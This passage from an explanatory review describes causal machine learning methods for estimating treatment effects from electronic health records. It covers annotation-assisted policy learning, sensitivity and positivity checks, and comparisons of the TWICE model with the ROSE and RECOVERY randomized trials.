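Some reasons for treatment appear in the record only as free text, such as a note that a patient has a cough or looks exhausted. A language model can turn the note into a list of numbers but may lose the detail that influenced the doctor. Arno and Demeester (2025), in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, propose that experts mark such details in the training notes, so that the finished model can work from ordinary records without these marks.

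The method first uses the annotations and the tabular data, together called *x*, to estimate each patient's chance of treatment *e* and expected outcomes with and without treatment, μ₁ and μ₀. It combines them with the actual treatment *A* and outcome *Y* into a rough estimate of the treatment's effect on that patient:

$$\Delta = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) + \frac{A - e(x)}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}\,\big(Y - \mu_A(x)\big)$$

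For a treated severe patient in the earlier example, *e* is 0.8, μ₁ is 0.30 and μ₀ is 0.40. Δ is +0.775 if the patient dies and −0.475 if the patient survives. Neither number means much alone, but 30% of these patients die, so the average is −0.10, the true effect. The average is still right if only one of the two estimates, the chance of treatment or the expected outcomes, is wrong. A second model then learns to predict Δ from the ordinary record and notes, and the hospital treats the patients with the largest predicted benefit.

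Arno and Demeester tested this on artificial records whose notes a language model had written, so they knew the true benefits. The table shows how well each method ranked patients by benefit after training on 4,000 records, where lower scores are better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Rank by risk without treatment | −0.22 |
| Rank by estimated benefit, no annotations | −0.51 |
| Rank by estimated benefit, with annotations | −0.56 |
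| The same, with a quarter of annotations replaced at random | −0.49 |
| The same, with one confounder never annotated | −0.51 |
| Rank by true benefit | −0.74 |

Most of the improvement came from predicting benefit instead of risk, since the patients in most danger are not always those whom treatment helps most. Adding annotations helped a little further, but a single missing confounder cancelled the gain. The researchers used the true symptoms as stand-ins for annotations, so nobody has yet tested the method with real experts.

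The choice of method greatly affects who gets treated. Using real intensive care records, the researchers ranked patients for antibiotics in two ways, by risk and by the benefit their method estimated. Only about 14% of patients in the top tenth of one list were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The data can't show which list is better.

### Missing reasons, missing patients and missing outcomes

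The 2026 roadmap by Tjandra and colleagues, *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, advises analysts to draw a causal diagram with clinicians before choosing a method, then look for violations of the assumptions. An unrecorded reason for treatment is the hardest violation to rule out, but a sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be to explain the result. In the example, the ratio of the weighted death rates is 0.75. A drug with no effect would produce the same ratio if all of the untreated patients but only half of the treated ones had an unrecorded condition that doubled the risk of death. Doctors who know the patients can judge whether that is plausible.

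To detect patients whom doctors always treat, Tjandra and colleagues suggest training a model to predict who gets the treatment. High accuracy is a bad sign because it means that similar patients seldom got different treatment. If doctors had treated all 1,000 severe patients, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and any estimate for such patients would be an extrapolation. An analyst can restrict the study to the kinds of patients whom doctors only sometimes treat, but the results then apply only to them. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest forecasting over a shorter period when, for example, everyone with a certain characteristic starts treatment within a year.

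The roadmap also warns against giving a flexible model every available variable. The dose of a drug may predict outcomes well, but it is part of the treatment, and adjusting for it as though it were a confounder can hide the drug's effect. Infections cause a different problem. Treating one patient can protect an untreated patient in the next bed, whose outcome then no longer shows what happens without treatment.

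Even if all the assumptions hold, nobody can check a forecast of untreated risk against a treated patient's outcome, because each patient has only one outcome. An ordinary AUROC measures how well the model predicts under usual care. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) instead estimates when patients who started statins would have fallen ill without them, and applies the usual measures to these estimated times. It needs separate estimates for "untreated" and for "do nothing", so developers have to choose the target before they can test the model. The test also depends on the assumed effect of statins, and if that assumption is wrong, a model built on it could still pass.

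Tjandra and colleagues therefore recommend treating the results as hypotheses for trials. They also suggest comparing several estimation methods, since agreement builds confidence. But methods that use the same records can share the same error. The four analyses that produced the 59% to 62% estimate for dialysis patients agreed closely, but all would be wrong if doctors chose transplant patients for reasons that the study did not record.

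### Comparisons with randomized trials

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, made one of the most thorough checks so far. They trained a model on the records of 127,332 intensive care patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Like FlatASCEND, the model generates possible futures for a patient. Adding a treatment to the record before generating them is a form of the g-formula. The researchers chose the expected direction of each effect in advance.

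The model reproduced all four drug side effects tested. For example, insulin raised the chance of dangerously low glucose by 3.1 percentage points. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect the tested outcomes, changed them by at most 0.6 points. Doctors rarely give a drug for its side effects, so side effects are less subject to confounding by indication.

The model did much worse on the measurements that doctors were trying to correct. In patients with high potassium, insulin raised the predicted chance of a result below 5.5 mmol/L within four hours by 1.8 points, as it should. But potassium chloride, which adds potassium, also raised it, by 1.3 points. Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, slightly lowered the predicted chance that a patient's blood pressure would be adequate within the hour.

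Two standard methods did no better. Boosted trees with treatment as an input estimated that norepinephrine lowered the chance of adequate pressure by 14.7 points and that insulin lowered the chance of a potassium result below 5.5 by 11.0 points. Inverse probability weighting also got the direction wrong for insulin, estimating a reduction of 22.7 points, but only 113 stays were suitable and the interval ran from a reduction of 47.1 points to an increase of 2.0. These errors probably arose because the records don't contain everything that led doctors to give the drugs.

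Lyu and colleagues also imitated two randomized trials. In ROSE, a drug that paralyses the muscles made no difference to deaths among patients with severe lung failure, and the model also predicted no clear difference. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated covid-19 patients by 36%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 49%. The model predicted a 5% reduction, with an interval from a 12% reduction to a 4% increase.

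The imitations differed from the trials in several ways, including the period they covered and how they measured deaths. The researchers also had to identify covid-19 from discharge codes, because the model had no virus test results. But the agreement with ROSE is not reassuring either, because no drug in the two imitations, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points. The model might have predicted no difference for almost any drug.
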